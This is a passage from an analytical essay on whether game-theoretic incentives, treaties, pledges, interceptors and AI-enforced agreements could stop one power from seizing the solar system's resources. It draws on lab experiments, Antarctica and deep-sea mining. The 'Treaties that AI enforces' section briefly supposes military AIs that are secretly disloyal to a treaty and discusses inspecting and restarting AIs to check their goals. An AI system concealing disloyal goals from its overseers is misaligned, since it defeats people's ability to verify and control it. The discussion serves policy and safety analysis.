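Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Barrett's explanation is that banning the harmful chemicals was worth so much to each industrial country that it would have banned them even if no other country did. The treaty mainly had to win over poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside it, and it restricts trade with non-members. By contrast, few powers would find it worthwhile to leave space unclaimed if the others were seizing it.

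Barrett's results apply differently to space. When one country pollutes, the others' efforts to cut pollution still do some good, so they are tempted to continue them. But if one power seizes space, the others' restraint leaves more for it to take, so their threat to join in remains believable however many of them there are.

A boycott is closer to the problem Barrett describes, because every power benefits when grabs are deterred, while each boycotter bears its own costs. If one of the nine victims resumes trade with an offender that has 90% of the resources, the offender's income rises by only about 0.2%, so the victim can tell itself that its defection makes no difference. But Barrett's limit on N doesn't carry over directly, because Barrett's model concerns benefits that nobody can be excluded from, and Barrett says it doesn't suit trade agreements. In the trade model above, resuming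 trade with the offender would raise every victim's income by the same percentage whether there were three victims or 30. How tempted they are to forgive depends on how much the offender has seized.

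## Evidence from laboratory games and agreements to leave resources unclaimed

The incentive constraint assumes that powers compare their payoffs correctly and act on the result. Economists have used laboratory games to test how closely people do this. Governments have made a few agreements to leave resources unclaimed in Antarctica, on the deep seabed and in space.

### Patience and temptation in the laboratory

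Experiments can't last for centuries, so experimenters reproduce the discount factor by ending the game at random. After each round of a prisoner's dilemma, a computer continues the game with probability δ, which the players know. With a δ of 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. The players then start again with new partners, often dozens of times, and earn cash for the points they score.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) is a survey that pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. To make the games comparable, the survey rescales the payoffs so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −ℓ. On this scale, g is the ratio of the temptation to the loss from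 punishment, and the lowest δ that can sustain cooperation is g/(1 + g). The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, has a g of 1 and an ℓ of 0.5.

People respond to the constraint, but mostly after practice, which a power deciding whether to seize most of the solar system would lack. In their first game, 51% of players began by cooperating when the constraint allowed cooperation to last, and 34% did so when it didn't. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. Patience also matters more with experience. For a game in which g and ℓ are both 0.5, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49% to 62% among beginners, but from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth game.

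Even with practice, many people defect when the constraint is satisfied and cooperation could last. In one set of experiments, g was 2.57 and ℓ was 1.86, so δ had to be at least 0.72 to satisfy the constraint. In the first round of the seventh game, 15% of players cooperated when δ was 0.5 and 20% when it was 0.75, so barely satisfying the constraint made little difference. The share rose to 30% when δ was 0.9 and 60% when it was 0.95.

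Across all the experiments, raising g by 1 reduced cooperation in the seventh game by about 12 percentage points. Raising δ by 0.1 increased it by about five points. Raising ℓ by 1 reduced it by about eight points, even though ℓ doesn't appear in the constraint.

### What a betrayed cooperator loses

The constraint leaves out ℓ because it assumes that the other player will cooperate until somebody defects. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo argue that cooperation is often implausible once players consider what they would lose if this assumption were wrong.

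Suppose a player thinks there is a probability p that its partner will follow the grim trigger, and that otherwise the partner will always defect. If the player follows the grim trigger too, it can expect p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ. If it always defects, it can expect p(1 + g). Cooperating is at least as good if

p ≥ ℓ / (δ/(1 − δ) − g + ℓ).

If the player thinks both possibilities are equally likely, this becomes a stricter requirement for δ:

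δ ≥ (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ).

Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011), derived a stricter threshold from general principles about how players choose between equilibria, and found that it predicted behaviour well. Their experiment had 200 participants and included a game with a very large loss from being betrayed. In the pooled data, this game can be compared with three others that have the same temptation (g = 1), the same patience (δ = 0.75) and the same usual threshold (0.5).

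| Loss if betrayed (ℓ) | Stricter threshold for δ | How sure a player must be of its partner | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 11% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% | 54% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 33% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 80% | 0% |

*Cooperation in the first round of the seventh game*

The last row comes from a single session with 20 people, so the true rate could be somewhat above zero. But the pattern is clear and fits the earlier stag hunt in space, where a power also had to be 80% sure that its rival would wait. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation satisfied the usual threshold but not the stricter one, people cooperated about as rarely as in a game with only one round. Even when it satisfied the stricter threshold, only 56% cooperated in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth.

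### Playing against a known grim trigger

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested whether fear of betrayal could explain all the missing cooperation. They had people play against a computer and told them that it would follow the grim trigger. Each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected alone got 120, and one who cooperated alone got 15. The best plan was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and defect in every round if it was below.

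In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games. The chance of another round took six values between 0.1 and 0.7. As it rose, first-round cooperation increased from 10% to 76% among the students and from 26% to 74% among the online workers. With human partners, the increase predicted from the pooled data is from 16% to 63%, even after 25 games. The students therefore responded more strongly to the chance of another round when they knew what their opponent would do.

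The participants still made many mistakes. Only two of the students and one of the online workers made the best choice in all 48 decisions. At a δ of 0.4, more than half of each group began by cooperating, although always cooperating earned an expected 125 points and always defecting earned an expected 140. About half of each group also went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, even though the computer was certain to keep punishing them. In a later experiment with students and higher values of δ, only 3% played perfectly.

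Some players made another mistake that is more relevant to a long reflection. They cooperated at first, then defected in the round they guessed would be the last. They had no reason to single out any round, because the chance of another was always the same, yet this mistake became more common with experience. Powers that had waited peacefully for centuries might similarly convince themselves that the agreement was about to end, and break it.

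People who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning earned more and made fewer mistakes with the grim trigger. Governments with expert advisers, or powers run by AI, might therefore follow the constraint more closely than students do. They would also have far more reason to think carefully than the students, for whom each point was worth one cent. At a δ of 0.7, someone who always cooperated could expect to earn only 60 cents more than someone who always defected.

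### Why small, repeatable stakes limit the lesson

The highest g in the pooled experiments is 2.57. The ratio of temptation to loss reached 980 in the first section's examples and could be far higher in space. No experiment of this kind can show how people would behave if breaking an agreement once might make them a billion times richer.

The players also can't keep an advantage, because within minutes they start again with somebody else. A test closer to a contest over space resources would let one player who defected successfully collect most of the points in every later round, whatever the others did. Theory predicts that raising δ would then stop helping cooperation, but the experiments described here can't confirm this.

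Punishment is also easier in these games than in a boycott. The most common strategies are always defecting, the grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The last two punish defection, so many people are willing to punish, but once a partner has started defecting, defecting in return is also the best way to protect oneself. The experiments are therefore better evidence that powers would join a race for resources than that they would give up valuable trade to punish whoever started it.

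### Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them and reserved the right to make their own. These nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Article IV leaves the existing claims as they were. While the treaty is in force, no country can make a new claim or extend an old one, and nothing it does there can strengthen its case for sovereignty. The treaty also bans military bases, and its leading members can inspect one another's stations at any time.

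The freeze has broadly held for more than 60 years. The treaty sets no penalty for breaking it, but an offender would risk losing scientific cooperation and prompting its rivals to press their own claims. This threat has probably mattered little, because ice averaging about two kilometres thick covers some 98% of the continent and nobody has found a mineral deposit there that would repay the cost of mining it. When the temptation is close to zero, the incentive constraint holds even if the punishment is negligible.

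Governments became more interested in Antarctic minerals in the 1970s, as oil prices rose and a research ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea. After years of negotiation, they adopted a convention in 1988 that would have permitted mining under strict controls. Australia and France refused to ratify it the following year, largely on environmental grounds, and it never took effect. In 1991, the treaty's members instead signed the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

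This reversal is the best evidence that the agreement rests on more than indifference, because governments had a workable mining regime and rejected it. But the price of oil had fallen by more than half since the start of the 1980s, so the profit they gave up was doubtful and distant. The same governments were less restrained when the profits were real, and their 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life allows countries to catch fish and krill within agreed limits. This comparison suggests that governments have left the minerals alone mostly because they expected to gain little from mining them.

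The mining ban has no expiry date, though people often say it ends in 2048. From that year, any of the leading members can call a conference to review the protocol, but ending the ban would require a binding set of mining rules and the consent of every country that was a leading member in 1991. If the conference adopts an amendment and it hasn't taken effect within three years, however, a country can leave the protocol with two years' notice. A rich deposit that was cheap to mine would test the agreement far more severely than anything has so far. Even then, no country could live on Antarctic minerals alone, so one that broke the ban would still need to trade with the countries it had cheated.

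### The deep seabed

Metallic lumps called nodules cover parts of the deep ocean floor and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The richest known area is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took effect in 1994, the seabed outside national waters is the common heritage of humankind. No state can claim any of it, and countries must share the economic benefits fairly.

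The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, manages these resources. It has given companies and governments contracts to explore, but commercial mining cannot begin until the members finish writing the rules. According to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), 46 countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while others are frustrated by the delay. The seabed regime resembles the proposed agreement about space more closely than the Antarctic Treaty does, because its members are postponing the use of a resource until they have decided how to use and share it.

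The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 law allows it to license its own companies to mine in international waters. In March 2025, The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, announced that its US subsidiary would apply for permission to do so. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) recounts that a month later President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to facilitate such mining. Leticia Carvalho, the head of the Authority, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

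The Authority has little leverage over the United States, which has never been a member and so has no membership benefits to lose. It has more over The Metals Company, because two of the company's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority. In July 2025, the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. One of the two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources, responded by suing. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that the subsidiary accused the Authority of a "breach of due process" and asked an international tribunal to protect its contract.

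The tribunal issued provisional orders on 18 July 2026 without deciding who was right. Two days later, the council extended the subsidiary's contract for five years. According to ICAS, the Authority had told the tribunal that its inquiry was still preliminary and that it had found neither subsidiary in breach. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* says the inquiry will continue. So 16 months after The Metals Company announced its plan, it was seeking permission from the United States while its subsidiary kept exclusive exploration rights under the international regime. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the council also ended its July meeting without finishing the mining rules.

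In June, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals, had cleared an early stage of the US process. By October, companies had applied for or received US rights to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the area the Authority had designated for mining, according to *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (Mongabay, 2026). Some of the claims overlapped.

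Two conservation groups also sued in the American courts in September over the government's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Even so, the company said in November that it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

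The temptation here is real but modest. Governments want new supplies of critical minerals, and investors evidently think a permit would be valuable. But many of the Authority's contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, which they blame on the missing rules. A recent sale in US waters also suggests low expectations. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. That price reflects the risk of finding nothing worth mining as well as the value of the metals.

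Besides cancelling contracts, other countries could refuse to buy the metals, process the nodules or let the mining ships use their ports. The record of sanctions gives some reason to doubt that they would accept the losses involved, but nobody will know until a company has something to sell.

The case is better evidence about outsiders than about broken promises. As in Barrett's treaty models, the United States can stay outside the convention and benefit from the members' restraint without breaking any commitment in it. The wait lasted for decades while commercial mining was unattractive, but came under pressure once a large country saw a strategic advantage in going ahead, even though the gain was far too small to make that country independent of the others.

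The slow response is also worrying. Some of the delay is reasonable, since an inquiry that follows due process is less likely to punish an innocent party. But in 16 months, an offender could grow to about 2.5 times its original size if industry in space doubled every year, and to about 65,000 times if it doubled every month.

### What space law already forbids

More than 110 countries, including all the major space powers, are parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II says that no country can appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and countries must consult one another before activities that might cause harmful interference. A country that declared Mercury its territory would plainly break the treaty.

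The Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify who owns material that somebody has dug up and taken away. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to settle this by making the Moon and the solar system's other bodies the common heritage of humankind, with an international regime to govern mining once it became feasible. Few countries joined, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens to own, use and sell resources they recover from an asteroid or elsewhere in space, but disclaims any sovereignty over the place the resources came from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, state that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They also provide for temporary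 "safety zones", in which countries coordinate to avoid interfering with one another's work. More than 50 countries have signed the Accords, but Russia and China have not.

Taking resources from space is often compared to fishing on the high seas, where a ship can own its catch without owning the ocean. The comparison is weaker when the resource is an entire planet, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to build a Dyson swarm from Mercury. Under the American interpretation, a company might claim to own every kilogram it removed from Mercury without ever claiming the planet itself. None of these documents limits how much of the Sun's light one country's collectors can intercept.

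Other countries would have good arguments against such a project. Removing a whole planet looks like appropriation "by means of use", and it would end everyone else's freedom to explore and use that planet, which Article I of the Outer Space Treaty protects. But the treaty has no court that can compel a country to appear, and it sets no penalties. Other countries would have to rely on protests, exclusion from joint missions and the wider forms of punishment already discussed.

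The lack of territorial claims in space so far is weak evidence that those punishments would work, because nobody has yet made a profit from mining the Moon or an asteroid. In 2020, NASA tried to establish a precedent for trade in space resources by agreeing to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, one of which asked for a single dollar. A country that wanted to seize far more could leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice, which would at least warn its rivals. But if it could argue that the treaty already allowed its plans, it would have no reason to leave and give them that warning.

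## Ways to change the terms of the constraint

If the cooperation premium k is only about 0.1, refusing to cooperate will deter one of two equal powers only if it could seize no more than 55% of space. A better-designed agreement could make k less important by changing the other terms of the condition

(1 + k)s ≥ (1 − q)f,

where q is the chance that the others stop a grab in time. The powers could reduce the seized share f, make the agreed share s more certain, raise q, add something that an offender would lose, or give up the ability to make a grab at all.

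### Opening space in small steps

Suppose two equal powers open the resources of space in n equal steps and split each step equally. One of them breaks the agreement by taking the whole of a step, worth 1/n of the total, before the other can respond. They then race for everything that remains and get half of it each. The offender ends up with

f = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)/2 = 1/2 + 1/(2n).

Its agreed share was 1/2, so the condition k ≥ f/s − 1 becomes

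**k ≥ 1/n.**

With ten steps, the offender gets 55%, and a k of 0.1 is enough to deter it. With 100 steps, it gets 50.5%, and a k of 0.01 is enough. Larger groups need more steps, because deterrence among N equal powers requires k ≥ (N − 1)/n. Ten powers with a k of 0.1 would need 90 steps.

Small steps make the threat of withholding cooperation more effective, but they can't replace it. If k were 0, no number of steps would be enough. The gradual cooperation that Lockwood and Thomas study has a similar limit. For example, two countries destroying their weapons may find them hard to rebuild, so if one stops, the other can only stop too. Suppose each unit of cooperation gives the other player twice what the cooperating player loses, and δ is 0.9. The players can get 44% of the way to full cooperation in the first period, 69% by the second and 95% by the fifth, but they never reach it, because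 a player who refused to take a final step would have nothing left to lose. The last step in space would be just as hard to protect, unless the powers had other dealings that would continue afterwards.

The condition k ≥ 1/n also understates the k needed for the early steps, because a power can use what it seizes to seize more. If one power took all of the first of ten steps, it would have a tenth of the Sun's output while its rival had only what was available on Earth, which would give it an advantage in the race for the rest. If each power wins later resources in proportion to what it already holds, the k needed to protect step m is 1/m. That is 1 for the first step, 0.5 for the second, and 0.1 only for the tenth.

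The powers could avoid this by starting with very small steps and making them gradually larger. If each step adds a fraction g to what they have already opened, k must be at least g/(1 + g) at every step.

| Size of each step, relative to what is already open | k needed | Steps from a billionth of the Sun's output to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 30 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 93 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 218 |
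| 1% | 0.01 | about 2,080 |

These figures hold only if the rival responds before the offender can take a second step, because nothing physically limits the offender to one. Gradual opening helps with this too, because the rival already has equipment in place. If both powers have 1,000 square kilometres of collectors and the rival takes one doubling time to respond, the offender gets two-thirds of the total. If the offender has 1,000 square kilometres but the rival has only one, the offender gets 99.95%.

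A slow start might also raise k. Chisik (1998) models countries that reduce their trade barriers gradually. As they specialise and invest in serving a particular partner, they have more to lose from a breakdown, which lets them reduce the barriers further. Powers in space could deliberately make themselves dependent on one another in the same way, although a power planning to seize resources would avoid doing so.

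The main drawback is that settlement would begin before the reflection had ended. With equal steps, the powers would have used half of everything by the halfway point, whereas growing steps would leave much more for later. With growth of 10% a step, the powers would reach a thousandth of the Sun's output after about 145 steps, and they could stop there until they had decided what to do with the rest. But the people or AIs living on that energy might still become numerous enough to dominate the remaining decisions.

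### Agreeing the shares in advance

A power that doubts it will get its share has less reason to wait. Suppose one of two equal powers could seize 55% of space. If it waits, it thinks it has an 80% chance of getting half and a 20% chance of getting nothing when the reflection ends. Its expected share is then 0.4, so k would have to be 0.375 instead of 0.1 for it to wait. Guaranteeing it half would bring the required k back down to 0.1.

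Such a guarantee would also settle much of what the powers had meant to leave open. Forethought asks whether future generations and digital people should have a share of space, how many star systems to leave as nature reserves, and what owners may do with the rest. If the powers had already divided everything, they would have to give some of it up to act on the answers. If they instead guaranteed themselves 45% each and left 10% undecided, the required k would rise from 0.1 to 0.22.

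One compromise is to make the agreed shares a default that applies only if the powers fail to agree on something better. Each power would then know the least it could expect. But each could also veto any conclusion that would reduce its share, however good the arguments.

Guaranteed shares are hardest to maintain when one power's prospects improve. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* how this can cause a war even if both sides know each other's strength and would gain from peace. A weak side that is growing stronger can promise its rival generous terms, but it will have little reason to honour them later. The rival expects this and attacks while it still has the advantage. In Powell's model, peace fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus the two sides gain by avoiding conflict.

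Suppose power A could secure 0.7 of space by acting today, leaving B with 0.3, but in ten years their positions will be reversed. With a k of 0.1, cooperation makes all the resources worth 1.1 to the two powers together. A will wait only if it expects at least 0.7, but in ten years B will insist on at least 0.7, leaving only 0.4 for A. The 0.4 shift in B's favour exceeds the 0.1 surplus from cooperation, so A seizes what it can today.

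Powell focuses mainly on large, rapid shifts. In many disputes a slower shift would be less dangerous, because the rising side could compensate the declining one out of each year's income. Powers waiting to use space have hardly any income compared with what is at stake. A very patient A would therefore still make a grab even if the shift took a century. Adjusting the shares to match each power's strength would not solve this problem, and it would reward both powers for building up the means to grab.

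Powell also considers bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. Small concessions need not lead to war, but one that includes a mountain pass or a river crossing might, because it can suddenly change who would win. In one version of the model, if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a concession makes war certain only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. Mercury could be like a mountain pass, since it provides both material and a position close to the Sun. Powers that opened space in steps would be wise to share control of Mercury instead of giving it to one of them in an otherwise equal division.

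Even well-chosen shares depend entirely on withheld cooperation to protect them, and increasing one power's share gives another more reason to break the agreement.

### Pledges that an offender would forfeit

A power could make its promise more believable by pledging something valuable that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Economists call such a pledge a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, argues that such commitments can support exchange and observes that they usually involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse.

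Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the example of an employer who pays to train somebody who might then leave for a better job. The employee can agree to repay part of the cost if they do. In Raub's simplest model, the pledge works if losing it would cost the giver more than breaking the promise would gain. For a very patient power, a pledge worth H would therefore have to satisfy

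H ≥ f − (1 + k)s.

With two equal powers, an f of 0.9 and a k of 0.1, H must be at least 0.35 of the value of all the resources at stake. If those resources amount to the Sun's output, a proportional power would have to pledge about 350 million times what it has today, so everything it owns on Earth would not be enough. A satiable power would need only a tiny pledge, but it was already easy to deter.

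A pledge could be large enough if the powers pledged assets in space and increased the pledge as they opened more resources. Suppose each step adds 10% to the resources already open, and each power leaves a fifth of its collectors where an interceptor could destroy them. An offender that seized a whole step would gain 10% of everything already open, but it would then lose a fifth of its own half, which is also 10% of that total. It would be no further ahead, even if k were 0.

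This works only if a third party can destroy the pledged collectors. If each power guards the other's pledge, the offender can destroy its rival's collectors when it breaks the agreement. It would then have 50% of the original total and the rival 40%. That would make it 25% larger than its rival, compared with 20% if it had seized the step without any pledges in place. Holding each other's pledges would therefore slightly weaken the agreement.

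David Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes a similar difficulty with deposits. A rice buyer can pay a deposit to show that they will accept delivery, but this gives the seller a reason to keep the money and sell the rice to someone else. The buyer could instead hand over something that matters only to them, such as a son. During the 12th-century English civil war between King Stephen and Matilda, the baron John Marshal gave Stephen his son William as a guarantee that he would surrender a castle if no help arrived within three days. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill William, John replied that he could have more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued William, and was also too soft-hearted to kill him.

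Both mistakes are possible in space. Other powers might wrongly think that a government would never risk losing its oldest cities or the good opinion of its citizens, when it cares more about galaxies. They might also hesitate to destroy collectors that supply energy to millions of people. An automatic system would not hesitate, but it might destroy the collectors in response to an accident. Raub's fuller model allows for such bad luck, as when an employee falls ill and never repays the employer's investment by working.

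Pledges can still be informative. Raub notes that an employee who moves house to be near a new job may be showing that they don't expect to leave. A power that refused to put any of its collectors within reach of an interceptor would give the others a reason to watch it closely, though it might have refused for fear of false accusations.

### Who controls the interceptors

A grab is easiest to stop before the offender's industry has grown, so the powers could raise q by placing inspectors at launch sites and interceptors near the Sun before anyone could expand. With two equal powers and an f of 0.9, q must be at least 39% if k is 0.1, and 44% if k is 0. With ten equal powers, any of which could seize half, q must be at least 78% and 80% respectively. Effective interception would work almost as well if refusing to cooperate took nothing from the offender.

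The difficulty is deciding who controls it. If one power did, it could stop everyone else's grabs and make its own. The powers could require a vote instead, but any voting rule gives some of them a way to misuse it. For five powers with one vote each, the options are:

| Votes needed to fire | Allies an offender needs to prevent it | Smallest group that could use it against the rest |
|---|---|---|
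| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | None | Nobody could be left out |

If three of the five votes are enough to fire, three powers could stop the other two from leaving the Earth and take a third of space each, instead of a fifth. The three would keep cooperating with one another, so a boycott by the excluded two would hardly deter them. If firing requires all five votes, the offender can veto its own punishment.

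The powers could also keep separate interceptors. If each of an offender's four rivals had an independent 50% chance of acting in time, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. But more interceptors would also mean more mistaken firings. If each of the five powers had a 0.1% chance of firing by mistake in any year, they could expect a mistake about once every 200 years. A power might also pretend to make a mistake to slow a competitor.

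The equipment is itself a danger. A power that captured the 330 square kilometres of collectors that supply a trillion-watt laser would be more than eight doublings ahead of a rival starting with one square kilometre. Interceptors would be safer, but less powerful, if they depended on fuel from the Earth and carried no machinery that could mine or manufacture anything.

The cost of guarding the agreement also matters, because the powers would have to pay it throughout the reflection. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powers with only the Earth's resources could likewise come to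 resent an expensive guard, and one of them might decide that a grab was the quickest way to stop paying for it.

### Treaties that AI enforces

Interceptors and pledges are meant to make a grab unprofitable, but a power could still attempt one. An AI-enforced treaty would remove that option. If it worked perfectly, the incentive constraint would no longer matter, and the agreement could survive even if k were 0 and the powers cared only about next year.

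Forethought describes how a government could make a constitution last in this way, and suggests that two countries could do much the same with a treaty. They would first train an AI to understand the text and to have the goal of enforcing it. Their military and law-enforcement AIs would obey the treaty, consult this first AI when the meaning was unclear, and stop anybody from building forces not bound by the treaty. The countries would store copies of the original AI in several places so that it would be hard to destroy. Later versions would continue to learn, and the countries could restart the original from time to time to check that these versions still had the same goals.

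Even if researchers learned to read an AI's goals reliably, inspectors would have to find every system first. Suppose a country declares 10,000 military AIs and 1% of them are secretly disloyal to the treaty. Inspectors who checked 500 at random would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one disloyal system. But checking all 10,000 would not help them find systems built in an undeclared factory.

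The treaty would also need to cover ordinary industry, not just soldiers and police, because a power could seize most of the solar system with mining robots that never attacked anybody. The enforcing AI would therefore need access to that industry and the authority to shut down a mine or a launch site. Governments and companies might find that much harder to accept than limits on their armies.

The period before the treaty takes effect could be especially dangerous. If one side's forces were already bound and the other's were not, the second side could seize resources while its rival was unable to respond, so each would want the other to go first. To keep either from gaining a large advantage, the powers could replace their forces with bound ones in small batches, with inspections after each. They would still depend on the older deterrents until the last batch was in place.

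A treaty that nobody can break could also preserve a mistake. It might ban "claiming" resources without saying whether a company may use them, in which case the AI would protect a company that took Mercury apart. Or it might ban any large structure near the Sun, and people might discover centuries later that they needed one to protect the Earth. Every power would have to agree to correct the text, including any that benefited from the error. The powers could let the AI interpret the treaty more freely, but then they would have to trust its judgment as well as its loyalty.

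### Expiry dates and early limits

To avoid locking in mistakes, MacAskill's essay for Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson likewise argued that every constitution and law naturally expired after 19 years, because the earth belonged to the living. If AI greatly speeds up thought and research, 20 years could be too long, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

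Temporary terms can also make an agreement easier to join. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to take part.

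For an agreement about space, however, an expiry date would bring back the problem of a known last round. A power that discounted the future by 0.01% a year would lose only about 0.2% of the value of seizing resources by waiting 20 years. If the treaty lapsed, such a power could spend those 20 years preparing to seize them. The old limits could instead stay in force until the powers agreed on new ones, but then any power that preferred the old limits could keep them forever by refusing to agree.

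A better approach might be to control the conditions under which the treaty expires. If two powers had equal industry in space on the final day, each could respond to a grab within a month, and industry doubled no faster than once a year, a k of 0.03 would be enough to prevent a grab. The treaty could therefore be temporary if the powers used it to reach a position in which withholding cooperation was enough to prevent a grab.

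Powers would probably find it easiest to agree on such measures before anybody knew who would lead. Suppose two powers are equally likely to end up able to seize 0.9 of space, leaving the other with 0.1. Each would get 0.5 on average from a race and 0.55 from an agreement with equal shares and a k of 0.1, so both should sign. Once one of them has pulled ahead, it can get 0.9 and has no reason to sign. It also has no reason to keep an earlier promise, unless the powers have since made that promise harder to break.

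MacAskill proposes several limits that governments could adopt early. They could ban ownership or use of some space resources, or require international approval for claims. A new law or treaty might also bar anyone from travelling beyond the solar system or claiming anything there without international agreement, perhaps with an exception for missions that inspectors have verified as scientific. MacAskill expects little resistance to such a clause because most governments think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. Without any limits, he expects a rule of "seizers keepers" to apply by default. He also warns that governments may realise large-scale settlement is close only a few years before it happens.

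A clause about other stars would not stop a power from seizing the Sun's energy, which would put it in a strong position to ignore the clause later. Limits within the solar system are therefore more urgent, but they are also more likely to upset companies that hope to mine asteroids. To make these limits more acceptable, MacAskill suggests that they could take effect only when needed, such as when AI began to improve explosively fast or when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

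Whether that second threshold is low enough depends on how fast industry grows. An economy that started at 1% of the size of the Earth's would take between six and seven years to match it if it doubled every year, and less than seven months if it doubled every month.
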